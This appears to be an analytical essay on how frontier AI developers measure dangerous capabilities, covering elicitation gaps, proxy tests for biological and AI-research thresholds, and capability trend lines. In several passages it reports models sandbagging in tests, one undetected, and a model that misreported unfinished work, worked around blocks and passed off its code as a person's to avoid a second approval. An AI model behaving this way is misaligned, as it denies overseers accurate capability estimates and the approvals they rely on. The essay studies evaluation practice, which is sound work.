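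The size of an elicitation gap can depend heavily on where it is measured from. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 0.3 and 1.3 points on the same two benchmarks, because they counted from the top of the range that published evaluations use. Evaluators who report an elicitation gap without its starting point could choose either number.

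Performance on cyber tasks shows the clearest continued growth with larger budgets. All ten models that AISI ran on its capture-the-flag hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular found the same effect on its own private tasks, with a limit of 1,000 turns. AISI's runs cost around $10 on average, so people outside government could afford them too.

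AISI also estimated the longest cyber task, measured in human working time, that a frontier model completes 80% of the time. It was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Tasks that take a person longer also take a model more tokens, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important in a report on catastrophic risk.

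McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised scores by 6.4 to 17.3 points on all five benchmarks where they could measure the effect. The gains should be read with caution because the score counts the best answer a model submitted. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points if the model learned after each one whether its answer was right, and 9.3 if it did not. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit works, while somebody following a model's laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks. The allowance for repeated attempts should therefore probably be larger for cyber tests than for biology tests.

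The scaffold can matter as much as the budget. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on five models, using a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points when runs spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The weakest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the scaffold's structure.

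Starace predicted before collecting the data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus gained more from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks than the smaller Claude models did. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points on those tasks. With 86 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of several points between the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds, so the 6-point difference means little. The 28-point difference is too large to explain that way.

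| Test | What changed | Change in score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo | Tools, room to reason, ten attempts | 0.05 to 1.00 | Glazunov and Brand |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Low to high elicitation | 33% to 62.2% | Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace |
| GAIA Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 | Worst to best of three scaffolds | +28 points | Starace |
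| Humanity's Last Exam, six models | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | +11.9 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| HealthBench, six models | 16,000 to 10 million tokens | +0.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |

Because the gap varies this much, a developer has to measure it on the test in question, or on a very similar one, rather than add one standard allowance from the literature to every score. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a test that keeps its old limit may understate capability more with each new model.

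### What people could draw out, and what deployment could

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates an upper limit on what a human adversary could get from a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates an upper limit on what the model might do by itself if something in its real work triggers dangerous behavior that did not appear in testing. A developer needs the human bound if it is worried about terrorists, and the generalization bound if it is worried that a model will insert backdoors into company code. In the second case, the gap between what the model does in tests and what it does in use has little to do with any outsider's skill.

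For the human bound, the developer uses a red team, people paid to attack the model, in place of the real adversary. The red team has to be at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try. No red team can stand in for the entire research community, which keeps inventing better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood therefore proposes testing for present conditions and repeating the tests as methods improve. That works while the weights stay on secure servers and the developer can still respond. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model if a later test reveals a larger danger.

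The generalization bound needs stronger assumptions. The developer has to list the reasons a model might underperform, then argue that training has removed each one or that it is unlikely. Some reasons are innocent: a model may imitate how a person would do the task when a less human method would work better. Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Training a helpful-only model will probably remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because it will show up during training. But the same training could easily miss a model that underperforms on only a few strategically important tests.

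Redwood suggests three kinds of evidence against sandbagging: the model cannot think of the strategy, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does not fail easy problems while solving hard ones. Redwood thought at the time that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. Muse Spark and GPT-6 Astra have since sandbagged in tests, Astra without detection, which undermines that assumption. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* says the company has seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that undetected evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

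A developer who can't rule out sandbagging can try to train it away. For this to work, the model has to sandbag on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, the training has to penalize the sandbagging, and the penalty has to change the behavior. Any of these conditions can fail. Suppose a developer trains on five dangerous tasks and tests on five others. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other AI systems, and that is one of the test tasks, the training won't correct it. Penalties also fail when graders can't tell a model's best effort from a mediocre one.

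Developers can test the method by training a model to underperform unless the prompt contains a password, then checking whether elicitation recovers the hidden ability without the password. Success is encouraging, but a model deliberately trained to underperform may differ from one that develops this behavior on its own. The test also works only for abilities that the developer already knows how to bring out, which Redwood counts among the method's fundamental limitations.

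### How developers word the allowance

The most common wording is "lower bound" or something similar. METR (2024) said its evaluation protocol was intended only as "a conservative early warning", and listed better evidence on elicitation among the improvements the protocol needed. According to Starace, METR also treats its more recent estimates of the length of tasks models can complete as reasonable lower bounds, while acknowledging that proper elicitation can make a very large difference. This wording is honest, but a reader who wants to know whether a model is below a danger level needs an upper bound.

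Developers sometimes use only an adjective to account for capability their tests missed. Anthropic, for example, called the risk from its missing techniques in 2024 "low" without saying how large the gap was. "Modest scaffolding improvements" is just as vague unless the developer says how many points count as modest. Anthropic has also asked its staff what a model could do with better scaffolding, but their answers are opinions about the gap.

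A developer can also treat a model as though it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* says the company deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". No allowance is needed here, because better elicitation could only confirm the decision. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, which OpenAI places at Critical, its highest level. The size of the gap between measured and actual capability matters when a developer decides that a model is below a threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and CB-2.

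Safety frameworks could require developers to justify how much effort they put into elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they show that their elicitation matches what threat actors would attempt. One framework got 50% on this criterion. It committed the company to using prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", but did not connect these methods to any estimate of what an attacker would do.

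### Curves, second teams and fixed margins

No finite amount of testing can prove an upper bound on a model's capability, whatever allowance is added, because an untried method might still work. Safety decisions can often rest on a narrower claim, though. For example, a developer can gather good evidence that a team with $10,000, a month and today's tools would fail to break into a power grid with the model's help, and can say when that evidence will be out of date.

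One way to report such evidence is a curve of score against effort. McFadyen and colleagues measure whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget by comparing the score there with the score at half the budget:

g = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth weak if g is below 1. If a model scored 28% with 25 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, g would be about 6.6, so the 30% would clearly not be a ceiling. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to success rates on its cyber tasks. Readers can use a curve of success rate against budget to find the rate at a particular adversary's budget, as long as that budget is within the tested range.

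A score that levels off as attempts increase can still understate what a model can do. With Meta's original prompt, all of GPT-4 Turbo's successes on the buffer overflow tests earned only half credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off near 0.50 however many attempts they allowed. With tools, the same model scored 1.00. A curve therefore shows only the effect of the kind of effort it varies, in this case the number of attempts, and a better scaffold might still raise the score.

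A second team can find ways to raise a model's score that the first team missed. If it gets a higher score on the same test, the first score understated the model's capability by at least the difference. Matching scores are weaker evidence that the first team missed little, because the two teams may share methods and blind spots. The effort spent on each model also matters. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon work, and less on the others. The RE-Bench case also shows that differences in set-up can make scores hard to compare. To avoid this, each team could run the other's scaffold on a few shared tasks. If the test is private, its owner would have to help.

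The remaining option is to set a margin before testing, as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card does in several places. On the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic set its threshold at 50% and the model scored 23%, leaving 27 percentage points for capability the test did not bring out. In a trial of planning for biological weapons, Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that the risk would stay acceptable if help from a model multiplied scores by no more than 2.8. The measured factor was about 2.1, so it could rise by about a third before reaching that limit.

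A margin doesn't prove an upper bound either, but it lets readers see how wrong the developer can be before the conclusion fails and compare that with gaps others have measured. The 27-point margin is slightly smaller than the 29-point gap that had been measured between low and high elicitation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the full SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had already put work into its prompts and tools, so the remaining gap was probably smaller than 29 points, but the card gives no estimate of it.

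A margin also has to allow for chance variation in test results. On a task about removing duplicate data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, against a threshold of 20%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 30%, so the true rate could have been above the threshold even with perfect elicitation. Anthropic noted that the result was close.

Setting thresholds in advance helps most if the developer also decides in advance what each result will lead to. On a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic would treat a score below 50% as ruling out the need for stronger safeguards and a score above 80% as indicating it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, between the two thresholds, which called for additional evaluation. Anthropic weighed this score against its other tests and kept the existing safeguards, but said that its next model might well need stronger ones. The thresholds show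 that the virology score did not settle the matter and that Anthropic's conclusion was a judgment call.

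## From test tasks to real-world danger

Developers reason from a proxy task to a real danger in several steps. They describe a threat scenario, identify a scarce skill it depends on (the bottleneck), choose a harmless task that seems to need this skill, set a cut-off score, run the test, and draw a conclusion about the danger.

The table shows these steps for two tests. The first is an RNA design task from the Claude Mythos 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026). The second is CoBench, a test of research skill from Anthropic's August risk report. That report covers Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company does not plan to release.

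| Step | Status | Novel weapons (Mythos 5) | AI research (Model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Chosen | A well-funded team wants a new kind of weapon but lacks world-leading specialists | AI automates AI research, and progress becomes too fast to manage |
| Bottleneck skill | Chosen | Designing new biological sequences | Working out why something went wrong |
| Task | Chosen | Design RNA sequences from a small set of data | Diagnose problems that Anthropic has already solved |
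| Cut-off | Chosen | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | 85% |
| Score | Measured | Above the cut-off | 62.8% |
| Determination | Judgment call | Below CB-2 | Cannot replace the research staff |

Only the score is a measured result, and even the score can mislead. METR's RE-Bench score for Sonnet 3.6, for example, was more than twice Anthropic's. The rest of the determination depends on choices people made, perhaps for good reasons, and a different choice at any step could have changed it.

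Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold even though it passed the RNA test, which is consistent if the tested skill is necessary but not sufficient. How much a pass should count depends on how many harmless models would also pass. Suppose 95% of models that could do the dangerous thing would pass a proxy test, and so would 60% of models that could not. A pass then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or one-eighth. As models improve at tests in general, the 60% rises toward 95%, and a pass provides almost no evidence of danger. Nobody knows the true percentages because nobody has a set of models known to be able to cause the catastrophe.

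Test tasks also resemble the real-world danger more closely in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, a model can attack a copy of real software, so the test is close to the real activity. In biology, most tests are done on paper or on a computer, but the danger depends on laboratory work.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic treats several of its 2026 models as above CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but below CB-2, its threshold for new ones.

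For CB-1, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 three kinds of automated test, each with a cut-off for "notable" performance. On two long virology tasks with a cut-off of 0.80, the model scored 0.91 and 0.77. It scored 0.56 on virology questions with images, where the cut-off was the expert average of 0.221. On a test of evading DNA synthesis companies' checks, it did not reach the lower of two levels of concern.

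Anthropic had no rule for combining these results and didn't need one, because it would have classified Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". It had been unable to rule out CB-1 for earlier models, and Mythos 5 was generally stronger. The automated scores only added some support for the classification. This is a reasonable way to handle a threshold when the safeguards already exist and the main downside of a mistake is that they block some harmless requests.

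For CB-2, Anthropic seems to have reversed the burden of proof, treating the threshold as uncrossed unless the evidence showed otherwise. It found considerable evidence that Mythos 5 was near the threshold, but not enough to conclude that the model had crossed it. The strongest piece of evidence came from an exercise on a harmless counterpart of the problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked for 16 hours with a partner skilled in using language models. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

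Anthropic wrote that this result suggested the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If all six teams had been equally good, general biologists would still have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. All the teams also had the model. To show that it removed the specialists' advantage, Anthropic would have needed to show that specialists did better among teams without it. The 40 to 95 days are graders' estimates, not recorded working times.

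Expert testers also described Mythos 5 as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. The model did well on the task of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble, even when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data. Earlier models had done worse with that data, which Anthropic had taken as a sign of poor scientific judgment. Anthropic could not take the same reassurance from Mythos 5's results, which partly explains why it called its CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

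The evidence on the other side came mostly from people's experience working with the model. It recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also tended to go along with a user's plan, sometimes after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic added two considerations that its evaluations did not capture. First, AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests, an effect the company knows best from software engineering and believes also holds in biology. Second, getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes expertise in both the science and the model.

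These are extrapolations. The second is less reassuring than it sounds, because the CB-2 scenario concerns a well-resourced team, which could presumably hire someone skilled at using language models.

The wording of the threshold mattered just as much. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel weapons from whether a model could "significantly help" to whether it could "functionally substitute" for rare experts. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so with the same test results it would probably have crossed the older threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that substitution is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

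Although Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2, it released the public version, Fable 5, with new filters that block advanced biology research, and planned to give vetted users the full capabilities. When it tested Mythos 5.1 in September, it again judged the model to be below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Researchers can measure whether models do worse in real work than on tests, at least when the work is harmless. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models were the best then available from Anthropic,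 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks used a harmless virus to model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol or teaching, and could try as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of the three core tasks, before the participants started.

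Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio above 1.

Benchmark results from the same period looked very different from the trial's. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, answered 43.8% of the benchmark's questions correctly, about twice the average for expert virologists with internet access. The two results are compatible because the benchmark compares a model with experts, while the trial compares novices who have a model with novices who don't. Predicting how much a model will help novices from its benchmark score requires an assumption about how much of the model's knowledge they can use.

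Experts had in effect made that assumption in advance. In a companion survey, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish, a ratio of 2.25. Those percentages were badly wrong, but the ratio might still be right, since 2.25 lies within the interval. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help, and better evidence that almost no novice could do the whole sequence in eight weeks, with or without them.

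The less demanding outcomes suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI would multiply success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The upper limit is just under the multiplier of 2.8 that Anthropic had accepted for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that figure applied to scores on written plans, not to laboratory work.

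Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. Expert users can tell when a model is wrong and ask a better question, but novices often can't. In one task, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so a lack of practice alone may not explain the gap. The groups with and without access both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

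The trial also showed that specialists can misjudge which steps are bottlenecks for beginners. They had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn the skills it requires by watching someone else. More than half of the internet group managed it, but other steps proved much harder than the specialists had thought. A developer that had built its proxy test around cell culture would have been testing a skill that wasn't the bottleneck.

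The trial is about as direct a check on CB-1 as anyone has published, since four-fifths of the participants came from scientific or technical fields and the threshold refers to people with that sort of background. It is still a proxy, because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, split the work into separate tasks, and used models that are now more than a year old. The trial supports much less about CB-2, because novices' difficulty in using a model's knowledge is a reason to discount benchmark scores only when the user is a novice. A team of experts would not have the same difficulty, and Anthropic's own crop exercise suggests that such teams can get a great deal out of a model.

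### CoBench and the 85%

Standard benchmarks are now of little use for judging whether a model could replace Anthropic's research staff, one of the two ways to cross the company's AI research threshold. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, and the company says it no longer relies on those tasks to make its determination.

Anthropic based its conclusion that Mythos 5 can't replace researchers mainly on experience from its own daily work. It used Claude to look for mistakes in a sample of 886 uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of them the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 9 it had worked around a block instead of stopping. If Claude's reading of the transcripts was right, these counts are measured results. The conclusion is an inference, and without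 a similar count for human staff it is hard to tell how much the mistakes support it, since an engineer who stated a guess as fact in 5% of tasks would probably keep the job. Some individual examples are more persuasive. In one, the model tried to pass off its code as a person's so that it would need one approval instead of two.

As Mowshowitz describes it, CoBench tests models on past problems from inside Anthropic that have since been solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview handles reliably, and measures the share for which a model finds the root cause. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic associates a score of 85% with a model that could fully substitute for its research staff.

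No model has ever replaced the staff, so nobody has observed what such a model would score, and the 85% cut-off must have some other basis. It may come from a human baseline. If researchers who had not seen the problems before could diagnose 85% of them, the cut-off would at least reflect the performance of the people a model would have to replace. Alternatively, around 15% of the problems may be unclear or badly graded, which would make 85% close to the highest score anyone could get. A model might then be able to replace the staff well before reaching it. The figure could also be somebody's informed guess, in which case a reader would want to know how wide a range that person thought plausible.

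The basis for the cut-off matters because scores are not very far below it. Model 2 scored 12.5 points more than Mythos 5. Another gain of that size would take a model to 75.3%, which is well under a cut-off of 85% but over one of 75%.

Filtering out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve makes the test harder for every model, and should make it hardest for Mythos Preview. Yet Mythos Preview scored 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced as the most capable model it had trained. CoBench may measure something that doesn't closely follow general ability. The difference could also be chance, which is much more likely if the test has 100 problems than if it has several thousand.

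Diagnosis may not be the bottleneck in research. Researchers also have to notice that something is wrong, decide whether it is worth their time, and judge whether the answer is interesting. A model given a CoBench problem can assume that somebody thought it worth solving and that a solution exists, so it could reach 85% and still be bad at choosing what to work on. The cut-off would then be too low as a test for full replacement, though a low cut-off is the safer error for an early warning.

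Mowshowitz agrees that Claude can't yet replace Anthropic's researchers, but he regards this as a high bar and thinks it is more useful to ask how far along the models are. CoBench is better suited to measuring that progress than to determining whether Claude can replace the researchers. It can't measure progress across the industry, though, because its problems come from inside one company. There is no CoBench score to compare with anything that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta reports about automated research.

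### Whether the reports explain their conclusions

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on AI Lab Watch, his site about the safety practices of AI companies. He argued mainly that developers report test results and conclusions but usually don't explain how the results support the conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But o3 had matched or beaten the expert baseline on several of the company's biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why the models weren't already past that point. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic gave cut-offs for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what the cut-offs meant or which tests its conclusion depended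 on.

This doesn't show that any of the conclusions were false. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, commented that he accepted the determinations in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, but mainly because of evidence from outside the card. A reader who has only the card can't draw on what someone who follows the field closely knows, yet the developer offers the card as the grounds for its determinations.

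Some of the missing evidence is available only inside the company. Anthropic used unpublished measures of how much AI was speeding up its research when it decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the AI research threshold. When an outside group reviewed the same topic in the February risk report, Anthropic gave it a nonpublic supplement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the supplement included an internal review and some results of monitoring for signs of acceleration.

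The developers reply that such a threshold needs holistic judgment. Anthropic describes its automated biology tests as one indicator among several, and one of its results shows why it might not want a strict rule. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the long virology task, while Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic read the answers and found that Mythos 5 wrote more briefly and often skipped small steps that earned points. Under a strict 0.80 cut-off, Mythos 5 would have been recorded as less dangerous than Mythos Preview because its answers were shorter, even though it is the stronger model.

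That is a good argument against letting one score decide, but not for leaving the reasoning out. Anthropic's treatment of CB-2 for Mythos 5 shows that a developer can use judgment and still explain it. In the card, Anthropic lists the strongest evidence for the threshold, the limitations it considered most disqualifying, and the considerations that no test had captured. Stein-Perlman's charge applies to this card much less than to the reports of 2025. But Anthropic still doesn't explain there what would have led to the opposite decision, such as how many original ideas the reviewers would have had to see.

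Without that, holistic judgment can also accommodate any result. Mowshowitz now expects a leading developer to change or work around its threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act with caution if a model is plainly risky but technically below it. He thinks the companies have made good release decisions so far, but he would still like them to honor thresholds that turn out to be inconvenient, because the original purpose was to agree in advance on how to respond to each finding.

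In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose a way to make such judgments open to inspection. A developer that uses tests to argue for safety would have to state and defend every assumption the argument depends on. They name three important ones: that the developer has thought of all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that its elicitation was adequate. They want regulators to halt development if the tests reveal unacceptable danger, or if the developer can't adequately justify the assumptions.

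Barnett and Thiergart also believe that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, so their rule could stop much of the work on new models. People who want a pause will see that as an advantage, but developers won't. Still, the first half of the proposal, in which companies write down their assumptions, is useful even if no regulator has the power to act on them.

For Mythos 5 and CB-2, the list would include at least three assumptions. The first is that the danger that matters is replacing rare experts, and that speeding up experts is not enough by itself. Anthropic's own statement that the model could materially increase an expert team's chances is a reason not to treat this assumption as harmless. The second is that a model that shows little originality in a 16-hour exercise would also show little over a project lasting months. Longer exercises could test this. The third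 is that the gap between tests and real work that Anthropic knows from software also exists in biology, and is about as large for experts as for other users. Testing this would require repeating the laboratory trial with trained biologists and current models.

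## Trend lines and forecasts

Anthropic's AI research threshold can be crossed either by replacing the research staff or by a doubling in the pace of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation. Testing a single model can't show such a doubling, so Anthropic places its successive models on one capability scale, fits a line through them and looks for a change in slope. The test scores are measured results, but a claim about pace also depends on how Anthropic constructed the scale and which models it included. A claim about models that do not exist yet is an extrapolation.

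### How the AECI works

Developers keep replacing saturated benchmarks, so an old model and a new one have often taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, deals with this by using item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score is

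score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Software searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models with no test in common still get comparable numbers, provided that other models and tests link them.

Anthropic introduced the AECI, its internal version, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It used data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few benchmarks and models link Anthropic's data to Epoch's, so Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

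The formula also explains why the strongest models are the hardest to place. If a is 0.1, a model 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 95%, and one 40 points above it should score 98%. The ten-point difference in capability changes the score by only three percentage points, which a few faulty questions could hide. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview in this sense, so its AECI score had wide error bars.

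Anthropic calculated those error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much a score depends on particular benchmarks in the collection, but not how it would change with a different kind of collection. Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. When Epoch AI built a version of the index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with about five months on the AECI.

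### A slope from eight models

To fit the trend, Anthropic takes each model's best configuration and drops every model that did not set a new record. It then picks a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the earlier records and another to the later ones. The *slope ratio* is the later slope divided by the earlier slope. A ratio of 2 means scores have risen twice as fast since the breakpoint as before it.

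An AECI point means little by itself, but dividing by the slope converts it into time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives a slope of about 13.6 points a year for the eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that line, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it:

Opus 4.7: 1.0 / 13.6 = 0.07 years, or about one month ahead

Mythos Preview: 5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months ahead

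Eight models can establish an old trend fairly well. If they came out at even intervals over two years and their scores scatter around the line by about 1.5 points, the slope has a 95% interval of about ±2 points a year, and a model released two months later should land within about 4.5 points of the extended line. On those assumptions, Opus 4.7 falls within that range and Mythos Preview falls outside it.

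The new slope is much less certain. Mythos Preview came about two months after Opus 4.6, and a line joining just those two models would rise about 48 points a year, give or take 25. The slope ratio could then range from 1.7 to 5.4.

The choice of breakpoint matters too. If the model at the breakpoint was on the old line, and the new line runs from there to the latest model, then

slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of the old line) / (months since the breakpoint)

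Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is wide mainly because the same jump looks steeper over a shorter period. With Mythos Preview five months ahead of the trend, a breakpoint two months earlier gives a ratio of about 3.6, and one six months earlier gives about 1.9.

Only models that set a record can affect the ratio. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and was near the old trend line, but Anthropic left it out because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also left out Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 155.5 against 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, whereas earlier launches had used 25. The rule makes sense for tracking the best model available, but it also means that the ratio published with Mythos Preview could not fall until a later model scored higher.

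### One jump or a lasting change

A single jump in scores can look like acceleration. Suppose a company's scores keep rising at the old pace of 13.6 points a year, except for a 5.8-point jump halfway through one year. A line fitted to that year would be about 1.5 or 1.6 times as steep as the old one, depending on whether it has to start where the old line ended. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz attributes Mythos Preview's position above the trend to its larger size, which would fit a jump of this kind. Only models from after the jump can show whether the pace has changed.

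By November there were several models, some of them unreleased. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single step at Mythos Preview. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain, and including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

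The 1.9 comes from a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the study's key evidence. The figure compares growth in the AECI since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025, so it describes how fast models improved, not how productive researchers felt. Mowshowitz later cited it against Anthropic's determination on Mythos 5.2.

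The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low on the index, which would exaggerate the company's later gains and be a reason to trust the 1.9 less. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the 1.4 would be less trustworthy.

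dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had Claude redraw METR's graph under several other assumptions. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. dprkay also considered the possibility that the whole pattern is noise, given how big the error bars are, and suspected that indexes like this one may favor straight lines because people write new benchmarks in response to new models.

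| What the analyst fitted | Slope ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Records up to Mythos Preview, three breakpoints | 1.86 to 4.3 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR, reported by Bot Mutiny |
| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | METR, reported by Bot Mutiny |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | METR, reported by Bot Mutiny |
| A jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 | dprkay |
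| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 | dprkay |

Every ratio in the table is above 1, so Anthropic's progress on these benchmarks probably sped up. Whether it doubled depends on choices the data don't determine.

Outsiders can't repeat the analysis for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta using public scores, because those scores leave out the companies' unreleased models. OpenAI has published a graph of how much its researchers spend on AI. dprkay reads it as showing that daily spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile roughly doubled between July 10 and August 15, to $7,500. Spending is an input to research, and nobody has shown how to convert it into a rate of progress.

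### Whether AI caused the speedup

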